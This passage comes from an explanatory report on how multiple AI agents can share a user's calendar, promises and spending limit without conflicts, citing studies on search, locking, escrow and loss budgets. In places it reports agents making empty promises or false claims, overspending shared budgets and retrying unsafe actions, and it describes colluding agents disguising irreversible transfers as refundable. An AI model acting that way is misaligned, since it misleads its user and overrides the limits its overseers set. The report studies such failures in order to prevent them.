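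In one example, a user asks to register for a certification exam at 19:00. The record shows that the user's workshop ends at 18:10, that they must collect their identity documents from a hotel by 18:30, and that the exam centre is 45 minutes away. According to Kim, Jang and Kim, these facts together leave no workable schedule, although no single one rules out the exam. However, a user who reached the hotel within five minutes could still arrive on time, so this conclusion assumes that the trip to the hotel takes longer. A solver would need the actual travel time.

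Other conflicts don't involve scheduling. For example, a user might ask for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend when the record mentions that the friend is allergic to shellfish.

The table below gives the share of requests for which a model reached the right decision for the right reason. In each pair, the first figure is for conflicting requests and the second for harmless ones.

| What the model received | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
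|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decisive facts | 79% / 94% | 77% / 98% | 93% / 90% |
| The whole record | 31% / 85% | 56% / 91% | 72% / 74% |
| Facts found by keyword | 42% / 84% | 40% / 91% | 57% / 78% |
| Facts found by similar meaning | 38% / 88% | 34% / 92% | 50% / 78% |
| Facts found by PACEMAKER | 53% / 85% | 59% / 92% | 76% / 79% |

With an ordinary search, GPT-5.4-mini handled more than 90% of harmless requests correctly but at most 40% of conflicting ones. An agent that misses the decisive facts in its search will see no conflict and approve the request, which is correct whenever the request is harmless. A developer who tested an agent mostly on ordinary bookings could therefore conclude that its conflict checks work when they usually fail.

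Giving the model the whole record did not solve the problem either, although the record contained every decisive fact. Even when given only the decisive facts, GPT-5.4-mini decided wrongly on 20% of conflicting requests and Qwen3-4B on 18%. These models therefore have most difficulty finding the facts, but they also make mistakes when combining them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was better at spotting conflicts but worse at approving harmless requests, so Ana would lose some good bookings.

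### Searching for reasons to say no

A search based on the request tends to return facts that resemble it. "Register me for the exam" has little in common with "the documents are at the hotel". PACEMAKER, the method that Kim, Jang and Kim propose, looks for counter-evidence in four stages:

1. **Plan.** A model names up to three ways in which the request could go wrong, such as a full schedule, an earlier commitment or a missing resource.
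2. **Search.** It writes a query for each of these and runs them alongside the original request. The results of the extra queries get more weight.
3. **Follow links.** Starting from the most useful results, the software collects the facts most similar to them, and then the facts most similar to those. A search for that evening's schedule might find the workshop, which could then lead to the hotel.
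4. **Select.** A model keeps the facts that bear most directly on the decision, and a final step answers from them.

With GPT-5.4-mini, PACEMAKER got 59% of conflicting requests right. This fell to 54% without the planning stage and to 52% without following links. Removing the final selection made almost no difference. The improvement over reading the whole record was small for two of the three models, about 3 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 4 for Gemini.

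Most searches still missed some of the decisive facts. With GPT-5.4-mini, PACEMAKER's top ten results included at least one decisive fact for 83% of requests, but all the decisive facts for only 13%. For keyword search, the figures were 63% and 5%. An agent can sometimes detect a conflict from only a few of the facts. The time of Ana's workshop alone would rule out another booking at the same hour, but the agent would miss the exam conflict if its search didn't return the hotel.

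All three models are small or inexpensive, so stronger ones would probably do better, especially at combining facts they already have. The records are tidier than a real inbox because GPT-5.4-mini wrote them and then split them into single statements. People agreed with the dataset's labels in about 93% of the cases they checked.

Larger models have also struggled with scattered information. *Claw-Anything* (2026) gives an assistant access to a simulated user's accounts and devices, with more than three months of activity and about 190,000 words of material per task. Each task involves ten services on average. GPT-5.5 completed 34.5% of the 200 tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 31.8%. The tasks require the assistant to take actions as well as find information, so the results don't show how often it would miss a conflict. But they suggest that access to all of Ana's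 accounts would not by itself make her agents reliable.

### Turning an agent's words into entries

Ana's agents can avoid much of this searching if they enter each promise in the registry when they make it, but they first have to recognise that they are making one. Tang and colleagues built a checker to detect this as part of their work on empty commitments, which are promises that an agent has no means of keeping. The checker has two main steps.

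First, a language model reads the user's message and everything the agent said and did in reply. It picks out each promise of a later action and records what the agent promised, who would do it, what would trigger it and what abilities it requires. For "I'll remind you at 9 am tomorrow", the action is a reminder, the agent would do it, the trigger is the time, and the required abilities are running later and notifying the user. The model has to ignore sentences that only resemble promises, such as "I can set reminders" or "you could set an alarm". The model is not given a list of the agent's tools, so its reading cannot depend on whether the agent can keep the promise.

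Second, fixed rules compare the promise with the agent's setup. A promise is empty if no tool can perform the action, if it falls due when the agent won't be running, or if it depends on a third party the agent cannot pass the request to. A language model decides whether the promise is empty only if the required ability is outside the standard list or the first step's reading of the promise was uncertain. When a suitable tool exists, the rules also check whether the agent called it in the same reply.

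Tang and colleagues compared the checker with 400 sets of human labels. When it reported a promise in a reply, people agreed 94% of the time, but it found a promise in only 69% of the replies where people saw one. The later steps were more accurate. On promises that both the checker and people had identified, its feasibility decisions matched theirs in 83% of cases, and its check for a tool call matched in 98%. The checker used GPT-6.1 Sol to read the replies, so the missed promises can't be attributed to a small model. Some of them may come from disagreement over what counts as a promise.

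For a registry, the missed promises matter most, because Ana's other agents cannot see them.

Ana could not use this checker unchanged. It skips text that an agent drafts on the user's behalf, because such text makes no promise from the agent to the user. But when her calendar agent emails the publisher, that text binds her. The checker also ignores offers, which Ana's registry has to include. And it tests only whether the agent called the right kind of tool, without comparing the details, so an agent that offered Thursday at 3 pm and placed a hold on Friday would pass.

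The order of the steps is still useful because the runtime can apply them before a message is sent. Tang and colleagues tried this with four open-weight models. When the checker flagged a reply, the model that wrote it revised it so that it promised only what the model had arranged. For assistants without tools, this cut the rate of empty promises and false claims by 42.5 percentage points, to about 3%. For assistants that could schedule tasks, it cut the failure rate by 12.5 points, from 14.8%, while wrongful refusals rose by less than one point. In that second group, telling the models beforehand to promise only what they had scheduled cut failures by just 4.4 points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.8 points. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so its errors limit how far these gains can be trusted.

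### What to give the solver and what to give the model

Dividing the work this way lets Ana's agents use a language model where meaning matters, and exact methods everywhere else.

| Step | Suitable tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a promise in a message | Language model | "You'll have the sketches by Friday" |
| Fill in its terms | Language model, with a question to Ana or the client if they are unclear | Whether "Friday" means noon or midnight |
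| Find related facts in old messages | Search guided by a language model | An exclusivity clause in an attached PDF |
| Decide what a clause covers | Language model or Ana | Whether two companies compete |
| Check totals and fixed appointments | Ordinary software | $600 + $600 > $1,000 |
| Arrange flexible jobs | Solver | Poster, logo and sketch in eight hours |
| Find which promises block a new one | Solver | c3, or c1 and c2 together |
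| Choose between clashing promises | Ana's stated rules, or Ana herself | Existing clients before new ones |

Models are a poor substitute for Ana in the last step. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose between five overlapping calendar events for ten invented users, whose priorities they had to infer from earlier decisions. Over a simulated year, GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of cases, compared with the 80% expected from random choice. Feedback on past decisions helped it only slightly. A system that Li and colleagues trained to record and update a user's priorities had an average error rate 55% lower than that of the strongest alternative. Ana could avoid much of the guessing by writing her priorities down.

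A "no" from the solver is safer to act on than a "yes", as with an out-of-date calendar. If the registry is missing a fourth job, adding it cannot make the poster, the logo and the sketch fit into eight hours, but it can make a timetable that seemed to work impossible. Before making a promise that would cause serious trouble if broken, the agent should therefore also search Ana's messages for commitments that never reached the registry.

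## How can a check stay valid while an agent reasons or negotiates?

A check shows only what was true when it ran, and another agent may take Thursday at 3 pm while the work agent is still writing to the games studio. Ordinary database programs barely have this problem because they finish quickly, but a negotiation can last for days. In a flight-booking test in *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent kept its transaction open for about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 0.3 milliseconds for a conventional program.

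### Three ways to protect Thursday at 3 pm

The work agent can lock the hour before it starts writing, take a hold that expires, or write first and check again when it is ready to send. A lock makes other agents wait until its owner releases it. With a hold, they get an immediate answer, and the hold expires on its own if the work agent crashes. If the work agent rechecks instead, it doesn't reserve the hour until it is ready to send.

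Suppose the work agent needs 40 seconds to write to the studio. Fifteen seconds after it starts, the publisher asks for the same hour, and the calendar agent needs 20 seconds to write a reply.

| Time | Lock | Expiring hold | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Work agent locks the hour | Work agent takes a ten-minute hold | Work agent sees that the hour is free |
| 10:00:15 | Calendar agent has to wait | Calendar agent sees the hold and starts to offer Friday | Calendar agent also sees that the hour is free |
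| 10:00:35 | Calendar agent is still waiting | Publisher gets an offer for Friday | Calendar agent passes its check and offers the publisher Thursday |
| 10:00:40 | Work agent offers the studio Thursday and releases the lock | Work agent offers the studio Thursday | Work agent fails its check and has to rewrite its message |
| Cost | 25 seconds of waiting | The publisher can't have Thursday, even if the work agent drops its offer | Up to 40 seconds of writing |

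All three methods prevent the double booking if every agent goes through the registry and, for rechecking, the runtime does the final check and adds the new entry in a single step.

A hold has to last longer than the work it protects. If the work agent takes eleven minutes over its message, a ten-minute hold will have expired, and the publisher may already have the hour. *When AI Agents Commit* gives a condition for relying on an expiry time alone. Let E be the time the hold ends, ε the largest error in any clock, and b the longest that sending can take. The runtime may start sending at time t only if

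t + b + 2ε ≤ E.

If a hold ends at 10:10:00, the clocks are each accurate to within one second, and sending takes at most five seconds, the latest safe time to start sending is 10:09:53. But email has no guaranteed maximum sending time. Ana's runtime avoids this problem by marking the entry "offered", which stops the hold's timer, before it sends the message.

### When each method gets expensive

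Rechecking adds little delay when conflicts are rare. If a message takes T seconds to write and each attempt fails its check with probability p, the expected rewriting time is T × p/(1 − p). For a 40-second message, that is 0.8 seconds if one check in 50 fails and 40 seconds if half do. Rewriting also costs money because model providers charge by the token, a unit of text. In the flight-booking test, one failed transaction wasted up to 100,300 tokens.

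A lock makes other agents wait. Locking one hour of Ana's calendar for 40 seconds does little harm, but agents read widely, and a system that locks everything they read can lock her whole calendar while one agent writes an email. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured such waits with agents that changed customer orders. When four agents worked on the same order, a lock on the whole workflow made them wait 112 milliseconds on average. They still waited 45 milliseconds when each had a different order and no lock was needed. These waits are short because the test used brief artificial pauses in place of reasoning.

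Locking the order only during each separate read or write barely reduced rule violations, from 4.97 per run with no lock to 4.91, because another agent could act between the read and the write. Rechecking prevented every violation without any waiting, but the agents lost work. In a version where GPT-4o-mini planned the changes, the system rejected three attempts per run with four agents and seven with eight, so all but one of the agents had to start again. The same would happen to Ana's agents if they all wanted the same hour.

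*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locking when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to work on the same item at the same time. Zhou and colleagues propose switching methods partway through a task. Their booking agents made over 90% of their writes in the final phase, which touched only 3% of the database rows. Their system therefore lets agents explore without locks and adds locks later, when a conflict looks likely and a restart would waste a lot of work.

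Ana's work agent could likewise write most of its message without reserving anything, then place a hold on Thursday shortly before finishing. If several clients often want the same hours, it should place the hold sooner.

In a negotiation that lasts two days, the work agent should discuss the fee and the brief first, and say that times are subject to confirmation. When it is ready to name a time, it can reserve the hour and make an offer that is open until, say, 5 pm that day. Locking the hour from the start would block it for two days, and waiting until the end to recheck might force the agent to withdraw a time it had already offered, possibly in breach of a promise.

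### Telling an agent what has changed

If the calendar agent books Thursday while the work agent is writing to the studio, only one line of the message is wrong, and starting again would throw away the rest. *CoAgent*, published in June 2026, describes a system that notifies the agent of the change. The agent then uses its language model to decide whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the steps that depended on the old information.

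The paper's main example comes from running software services. One agent repairs three services that are running a bad version. Another creates a test copy, known as a canary, of one of those services. The second agent reads the version number before the repair, so it copies the bad version. The first agent listed the services before the canary existed, so it doesn't repair the canary. Both agents report success, although the canary is still running the bad version.

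The table gives the timings for this case, and the average speed across ten pairs of tasks that the researchers designed to clash.

| Method | Canary case | Average speed | Main problem across the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | 1× | No time saved |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 53.1 s | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
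| Recheck and restart | 63.7 s | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 s | 1.4× | Agent misjudged the notice in 5% of trials |

With locks, the agents deadlocked because each held something the other needed, and the system had to stop one and undo its work. With rechecking, the canary agent discarded about 32 seconds of work. With notification, the same agent changed one setting and finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the other agent's change. Across the ten pairs, notification used 1.15 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, and restarting used 1.83 times as many.

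If the system only notifies agents of each other's changes, they can keep revising their work forever. For example, if one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x, each change makes the other agent's result out of date. The system prevents this by ranking the agents when they start. It notifies later-ranked agents of changes by earlier-ranked ones, but not the reverse. If an agent acts out of order, the runtime undoes its change and reapplies it in the right place.

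These results come from ten trials of each pair with one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. The tasks always clashed, so the results show rechecking at its worst. If Ana's agents rarely want the same hour, restarting now and then may take less work than building a notification system.

The method also loses much of its advantage when an agent makes promises. Nobody can unsend an email or simply undo a payment, so the runtime blocks such actions until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. Ana's work agent could draft a message to the studio while the calendar agent was busy, but couldn't send it. If the calendar agent spent two days negotiating, the studio would wait two days. Ana could instead use notices to keep drafts up to date and holds in her registry to decide who gets the hour. The registry would also catch cases where an agent misjudged a notice.

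### Must every input stay the same?

Anyone who rechecks a decision has to define what "still valid" means. *When AI Agents Commit*, from September 2026, gives two definitions.

- **Cognitive Serializability** requires every fact the agent was given, including the policy it followed, to be the same when the action takes effect as when the agent read it.
- **Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission** allows those facts to change, provided that the final action is valid under the current facts and policy.

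Suppose Ana's purchasing agent wants to order a $300 tablet. It reads that the fleet has spent $200 of its $1,000 budget, then compares shops. Meanwhile, the work agent spends another $250. The order fails the strict test because the amount spent has changed from $200 to $450. It passes the weaker test because the new total would be $450 + $300 = $750, still within the budget.

The weaker test has to use all the current facts together. Suppose Ana also cuts the budget to $700. If the runtime uses only the new spending, the total is $750, which is under the old limit of $1,000. If it uses only the new limit, the total is $200 + $300 = $500, which is under $700. The order passes both times, but the runtime should reject it because the current total of $750 exceeds the current limit of $700. The runtime must also keep both numbers from changing until it has recorded the purchase.

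The strict test can catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose the agent is buying a tablet because of a note that the old one is broken. If Ana then updates the note to say the old one works again, the strict test stops the order. The weaker test would allow it unless a rule required Ana to still need a tablet. But the strict test would also stop the order if she only corrected a spelling mistake in the note.

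*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the specific conditions that justify each action and rechecking only the conditions that a change affects. In the paper's example, an agent may refund a customer up to £100 and has decided to refund £80.

| What changes before the refund | What the runtime does |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name | Updates the name and continues |
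| The limit falls to £90 | Continues |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Sends the case back for a new plan |
| Another worker has already paid the refund | Blocks the refund |

Their program made the right decision in all 210,000 runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, and developers had written out every condition. When the researchers deleted the link to the deciding fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, the program wrongly approved nearly the same shares of unsafe cases (0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%).

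*When AI Agents Commit* also tests a prototype on simulated purchasing agents, which pause for an average of 1.4 seconds in place of reasoning. The checks added 3.22 milliseconds on average, and no more than 8.41 milliseconds in 99% of transactions. That delay would be negligible for an agent that takes 20 seconds to decide. Most of the delay came from locking records and verifying signed reservations from outside services. It would be far longer if a real supplier took a minute to grant a reservation.

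The choice of test made a larger difference. When the facts behind 20% of the transactions changed, the prototype completed 80.1% of all transactions under the strict test and 92.8% under the weaker one. The weaker test allowed nearly two-thirds of the affected transactions because the purchases still followed the rules.

The safety results are less convincing. The paper reports that the prototype correctly handled all 28 types of planned fault in 100 runs each. But for one fault type, it approved an order for 60 units when the existing exposure was 45 and the cap was 80. The total would be 105, so the prototype should have rejected the order, as another passage in the paper says. The error may be in the write-up or in the program's rule, but either way this case isn't evidence that the weaker test is safe.

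### How often does a change matter?

A system that blocks an action after any change in the data will also block many safe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured these false alarms in 16 computer-administration tasks, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data just before each action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others only updated something irrelevant, such as an audit note.

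Researchers compared three guards, which are checks that run as the action takes effect. The first blocked the action if anything in the system had changed. The second blocked it if the record had a new version number. The third checked only the facts the action depended on.

| What the guard checked | Harmless changes that triggered a block | Unsafe actions allowed under the planned conditions | Additional hazards missed, out of five |
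|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| The record's version | 80% | 0 | 2 |
| The relevant facts | 0% | 0 | 5 |

In Ana's calendar, the second guard would reject a booking if someone had added a note to Thursday's entry, while the third would check only whether the hour was still free. The third guard avoids false alarms, but it missed all five additional hazards, including an expired approval, because its rules didn't cover them. The broader guards caught three of the five because those changes also altered the record's version.

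The study can't show how often changed data makes an action wrong in ordinary use. Without a guard, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, but the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes. In the simulation above, the share of purchases that survived a change also depends on made-up changes. *CoAgent* says most overlaps are harmless but doesn't count them. Ana could find her own rate by logging each block and whether the change mattered.

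A version check also depends on whether the model or the runtime keeps track of the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, the guard allowed unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. When the runtime recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe actions.

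The explanation an agent gets when its action is blocked affects what it does next. In a test where every retry would have been unsafe, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they saw the current data and were told which condition had failed. Ana's runtime should therefore tell the agent that the publisher has Thursday at 3 pm, not just that the calendar has changed.

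Some conditions depend on more than one record. One task was to delete a file only if no job was using it, with the list of jobs stored in a separate table. Even when the delete command included a check of that table, it deleted the file in all 100 trials where a job was being added at the same moment. It never deleted the file when both operations first had to lock the file's record. This lock is held much more briefly than one that lasts while an agent thinks, because the software takes it only when it is ready to act. The median deletion took 2.31 milliseconds with the lock and 2.11 without it. Ana could protect her exclusivity clause the same way, by making agents lock one shared record before they add either a contract or a booking.

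### Facts in someone else's system

Ana's runtime can lock her calendar but not a shop's stock or a client's internal approvals. Lyu and colleagues tested a refund whose limit was stored outside the order record. The limit fell after the software checked it, but the refund still went through in all 100 trials because the order itself hadn't changed. When the final step also checked the version of the refund policy, it blocked all 100 refunds.

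That solution works only if the final step can check the outside record. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, permission came from a separate service and could disappear after the agent had checked it. The agent acted unsafely in 9.1% of trials when the researchers timed changes to fall between the check and the action, and in at most 0.5% when changes came at random times. A short gap between the two makes the error rare but still possible.

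The other party can help keep a check valid. According to *When AI Agents Commit*, an outside service can reserve the exact thing the agent relied on until the transaction is complete, guarantee that the fact will stay true for long enough, or join a shared commit, in which both systems complete the transaction or neither does. For example, a shop could reserve a tablet at $300 until Ana's runtime has recorded the order. An ordinary "in stock" label on a web page provides none of these protections.

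Without such help, a method that rules out mistakes can never go ahead. The paper proves this by much the same reasoning as Heng's theorem about hidden facts. If Ana's runtime can't distinguish a shop that has the tablet from one that has just sold it, the runtime can rule out a mistaken order only by never ordering.

Ana's runtime also can't guarantee that two outside actions both succeed or both fail unless the outside services support it, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. For example, her agent might accept a workshop in another city and then fail to buy the train ticket. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, delays outside actions until its checks are complete and relies on audits or compensation after that.

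Holding messages back still prevents many errors. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an agent prepared an email that it should not send, for example because a later step had failed. Their system stopped all 500 emails, whereas all 500 went out without it. But when the researchers mislabelled the email tool, so that the system didn't treat its messages as irreversible, 300 got through.

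Ana's agents can make a promise conditional on whatever is still uncertain. If the workshop depends on a train ticket, the agent can accept on the condition that Ana gets a seat. If the tickets sell out before the agent can buy one, she owes the client nothing.

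## How can agents share a spending limit?

Only one client can book Ana for Thursday at 3 pm, but several agents can each spend part of her $1,000. She can keep the money in one central balance, where any agent can use any dollar as long as it can reach the balance. Or she can give each agent its own share, which it can spend even when it has lost contact with the others. Overspending happens in practice, and Zhu and Wang cite an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns in live systems.

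### One balance or separate shares

Ana's runtime checks each payment against a central balance and subtracts it in a single step. If the purchasing agent orders a $600 monitor, $400 remains, and the runtime refuses the work agent's $600 payment for a trade-fair stand. The runtime has to be able to refuse because Heng's agents overspent even when they could see the count.

Giving each agent its own copy of the balance is unsafe during an outage. Two agents sharing a $1,000 limit could each pay $600 and record "$400 left". The copies would match when the connection returned, so nothing would look wrong, even though Ana had paid $1,200.

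Escrow avoids this by giving each dollar to one spender at a time. Patrick O'Neil described a version for databases in 1986, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*. A transaction sets aside the amount it may need, and other transactions can use the rest. Bounded counters, a later design, divide the amount among separate copies of a database, so each copy can subtract from its share while disconnected.

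The reason this is safe takes two lines. Let B be the budget, rᵢ the amount agent i may still spend, and sᵢ the amount it has spent. Agent i may make a payment x only if x ≤ rᵢ, and the payment moves x from rᵢ to sᵢ. The total therefore never changes:

Σ rᵢ + Σ sᵢ = B.

Each agent gets part of the spending limit and can't spend more than it has left, so the agents' total spending can never exceed the limit. An agent can follow this rule without knowing what the others have spent.

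### When one agent needs $600

Suppose Ana gives her purchasing agent and her work agent $500 each.

| Event | Purchasing agent may spend | Work agent may spend | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana divides the budget | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Purchasing agent tries to buy the $600 monitor and fails | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Work agent hands over $100 | $600 | $400 | $0 |
| Purchasing agent buys the monitor | $0 | $400 | $600 |
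| Work agent tries to book the $600 stand and fails | $0 | $400 | $600 |

The agents can't overspend, but the first attempt to buy the monitor fails even though neither agent has spent anything. A central balance would have allowed the purchase. The other agent can transfer $100 to the purchasing agent, but only while the two can communicate. During an outage, the purchasing agent would have to wait or buy a cheaper monitor.

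Dividing the money works less well with more agents. If Ana split it equally among ten, none could buy a $300 tablet. Zhu and Wang point out that idle agents tie up money, and that a system that creates new agents as it works has to set money aside for the largest number it might need. Ana could compromise by giving each of her two agents $200 and keeping $600 in a central balance. Both could then buy small items during an outage, and either could buy the monitor while connected to the central balance.

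A transfer between agents can also go wrong. If the work agent sends $100 and the message is delayed, it might assume the message was lost and take the money back after a minute. When the message arrives, both agents could spend the same $100. In Zhu and Wang's design, money in transit belongs to neither agent until one shared record permanently marks the transfer as accepted or cancelled.

An agent must take the same care when it delegates to helpers. Ana's work agent can safely tell two helpers that they may both buy stock photos, but it can't give both of them the last $50. A third agent that receives reports from both helpers also can't add up the balances they mention, because both may be referring to the same $50. Zhu and Wang therefore require agents to transfer money from one to another, so that mentioning a balance in a message doesn't give anyone the right to spend it.

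### A refund that comes too early

Even separate shares can fail if a system treats silence as proof that a payment failed. In October 2026, Zhu and Wang illustrated this error with a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B. The table, based on their example, shows what the system's records would contain.

| Step | Payments the records show as available | Payments actually made |
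|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting, assumes A has crashed and refunds its share | 1 | 1 |
| B uses the refunded share to make another payment | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

If each payment had been $500, Ana would have spent $1,500 from a $1,000 budget. Every step looked reasonable when it happened, and neither worker spent more than the records allowed.

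The mistake was to fund A's payment and B's second payment with the same money. Idempotency keys would not have prevented it, because they catch only repeats of the same request, and these were separate requests.

### Keeping uncertain payments charged

Zhu and Wang prevent this error by putting every dollar of the budget in exactly one of six categories:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

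Partway through the month, Ana's $1,000 might look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent may spend it | $330 |
| In transit | One agent has sent it to another, which hasn't accepted it yet | $100 |
| Reserved | The runtime has set it aside for a payment it hasn't sent | $80 |
| Quarantined | The payment may have gone out, and the outcome is unknown | $300 |
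| Committed | A receipt confirms the payment | $150 |
| Forfeited | The outcome is still unknown, and Ana has given up on reusing the money | $40 |

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a tablet that will cost at most $320 with shipping. The runtime reserves $320 and moves it to quarantine just before sending the order. If the shop returns a receipt for $300, the runtime commits $300 and makes the other $20 available again.

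As with any promise, the runtime records the payment before sending it. If it crashes while the money is only reserved, it can tell from its records that the order never went out and free the money. Once the money has moved to quarantine, it stays charged against the limit even if the runtime crashed before the order went out.

Suppose an hour passes without a reply. A refund would be safe if the shop never received the order, but if the shop accepted it and the reply is late, a refund would let another agent spend the same money. As in Li's proof about retries, waiting can't distinguish these cases unless the longest possible delay is known.

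The money can leave quarantine in three ways:

- **The payment succeeded.** The runtime receives an authenticated receipt and commits the amount on it.
- **The payment can't happen.** The payment service confirms that it never accepted the request and has blocked it from now on. "We have no such order" is not enough, because the request may still be on its way.
- **Ana writes it off.** The money becomes permanently unavailable under this budget, even if a receipt turns up later. It may still be in her bank account, so she could issue a new budget after checking her statement.

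A ledger can add up correctly and still miss a payment. After B's second payment in the example above, the records show two payments from a budget of two, while A's original payment is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second requirement. Every real payment must have exactly one reservation behind it, and

actual cost of confirmed payments + maximum cost of uncertain payments ≤ Issued.

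This depends on the payment service as well as on Ana. The service has to keep each charge within the agreed maximum, recognise repeated requests and report what happened to earlier ones. If it only issues receipts, an uncertain payment might count against the limit forever. If the only evidence of a payment is the agent's own report, the ledger may not match what Ana paid. Like the registry, the ledger covers only what goes through it.

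Zhu and Wang tested the design with a program that explored all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two units of budget and two actors, and none broke the rules. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the program found a failure within a few steps. They also ran ten scenarios with real databases, killing a process nine times, and again found no violations. These tests involved no language model or real payment service, and the database prototype didn't cover transfers between separate stores. The results are good evidence for the accounting, but Ana would still have to find payment services that offer the guarantees the design depends on.

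### The last $300 during an outage

A more flexible system might leave some money unassigned and let whichever agent needs it first take it, even during an outage. Zhu and Wang prove that this can't be safe. Suppose $300 is left, both of Ana's agents know it, and then they lose contact. She wants two guarantees:

1. Either agent can spend the $300 immediately, using only what it knows.
2. The agents never spend the $300 twice.

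If only the purchasing agent or only the work agent needs the money one afternoon, the first guarantee requires that agent to pay. If both need it, each has exactly the information it would have if it were the only one, so both pay. Together they spend $600, which breaks the second guarantee.

Letting each agent decide at random doesn't solve this. If each one sometimes pays when it is alone, then sometimes both will pay.

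When agents that share a spending limit lose contact, the CAP theorem implies that they can't all keep spending freely and still be sure of staying within the limit. Escrow protects the limit by restricting what each agent can spend while disconnected. For example, Ana decides before an outage which of her two agents owns the $300 they share. That agent can spend it while disconnected, and the other has to wait.

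### Limiting possible losses

A spending limit treats a $600 monitor that Ana can return the same as a $600 stand that she can't cancel. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a separate limit on residual loss, the part of a payment still lost after any refund, cancellation or resale. The paper dates from September 2026 and comes from the same group as *Atomix*.

Its main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company will tolerate $250,000 of residual loss across the fleet in one trading day. On an ordinary day, the agents buy at different times and stay within the $250,000 limit. Then a supplier's price alert gives all 50 a reason to buy at once.

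Mohammadi simulated this day in 1,000 time steps. The median order was about $15,000, and the company could recover 75% of an order's value on average. At each step, each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in calm periods and a 5% chance during a burst of 50 steps. That works out to about 24 proposed orders across the calm periods and 125 in the burst.

Before an order goes out, the runtime works out a charge c, which is the residual loss that 95% of such orders would not exceed. In the simulation this was 52% of the order's value, so a $15,000 order had a charge of $7,800. The runtime then follows an admission algorithm:

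1. It finds every budget the order falls under: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's.
2. For each of them, it checks that reserved + committed + c ≤ limit.
3. If any check fails, it refuses the order.
4. If they all pass, it adds c to the reserved amount in every budget.

The runtime checks the limits and adds the charges in one step. If the company's budget already holds $245,000 in charges, the charge for a $15,000 order would bring the total to $252,800, so the runtime refuses the order. The runtime later confirms or cancels each accepted charge, as it would a hold. Eberhardt and Habiba's airline uses the same kind of check, but sets aside the full cost of each deal.

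### What the simulation found

Mohammadi compared this shared budget with individual checks, which limited only each agent's order size and frequency. The fleet exceeded the $250,000 limit in all 300 runs with individual checks and in none of the 300 with the shared budget. This puts the shared budget's true failure rate below 1.3% with 95% confidence, provided the charges are right.

| Agents | Average residual loss with individual checks | With the shared budget |
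|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With 50 agents, individual checks therefore led to an average residual loss of about $600,000. With 1,000 agents, the loss reached 48 times the limit because Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 as the fleet grew, and 20 times as many agents produced 20 times the loss. A company with 1,000 agents would probably set a higher limit, but it would still need a way to enforce it.

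The shared budget stays near half the limit because it sets aside 52% of each order's value, while the average loss is 25%.

This safety means fewer orders go through. The shared budget admitted all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders during it. Afterwards, even routine orders had to wait until the budget reset. When a human or other authority could approve up to 50 further orders, the share of later orders that went through rose to 93%, but this added $75,000 in exposure. Making the budget larger than the company's real tolerance also lets more orders through, but when the budget was twice the tolerance, up to a third of runs exceeded the tolerance.

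A circuit breaker that stops all the agents once they have lost too much is a weaker alternative, because they have already placed the orders by the time it reacts. A breaker with instant loss data still ended at 1.03 times the limit, and one whose data arrived 50 steps late ended at 2.2 times.

The shared budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass individual checks. Those checks let the full amount through, while the shared budget held it to $459,000 because splitting a payment doesn't reduce the total charged to the budget.

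### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the sum of the charges, so it limits real losses only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi tested several ways the charges could be too low.

| What goes wrong | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| The runtime charges half as much as it should | 32% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The share the company can recover falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | 59% |
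| Recovery falls in the same way, and the runtime raises its charges five steps later | 39% |

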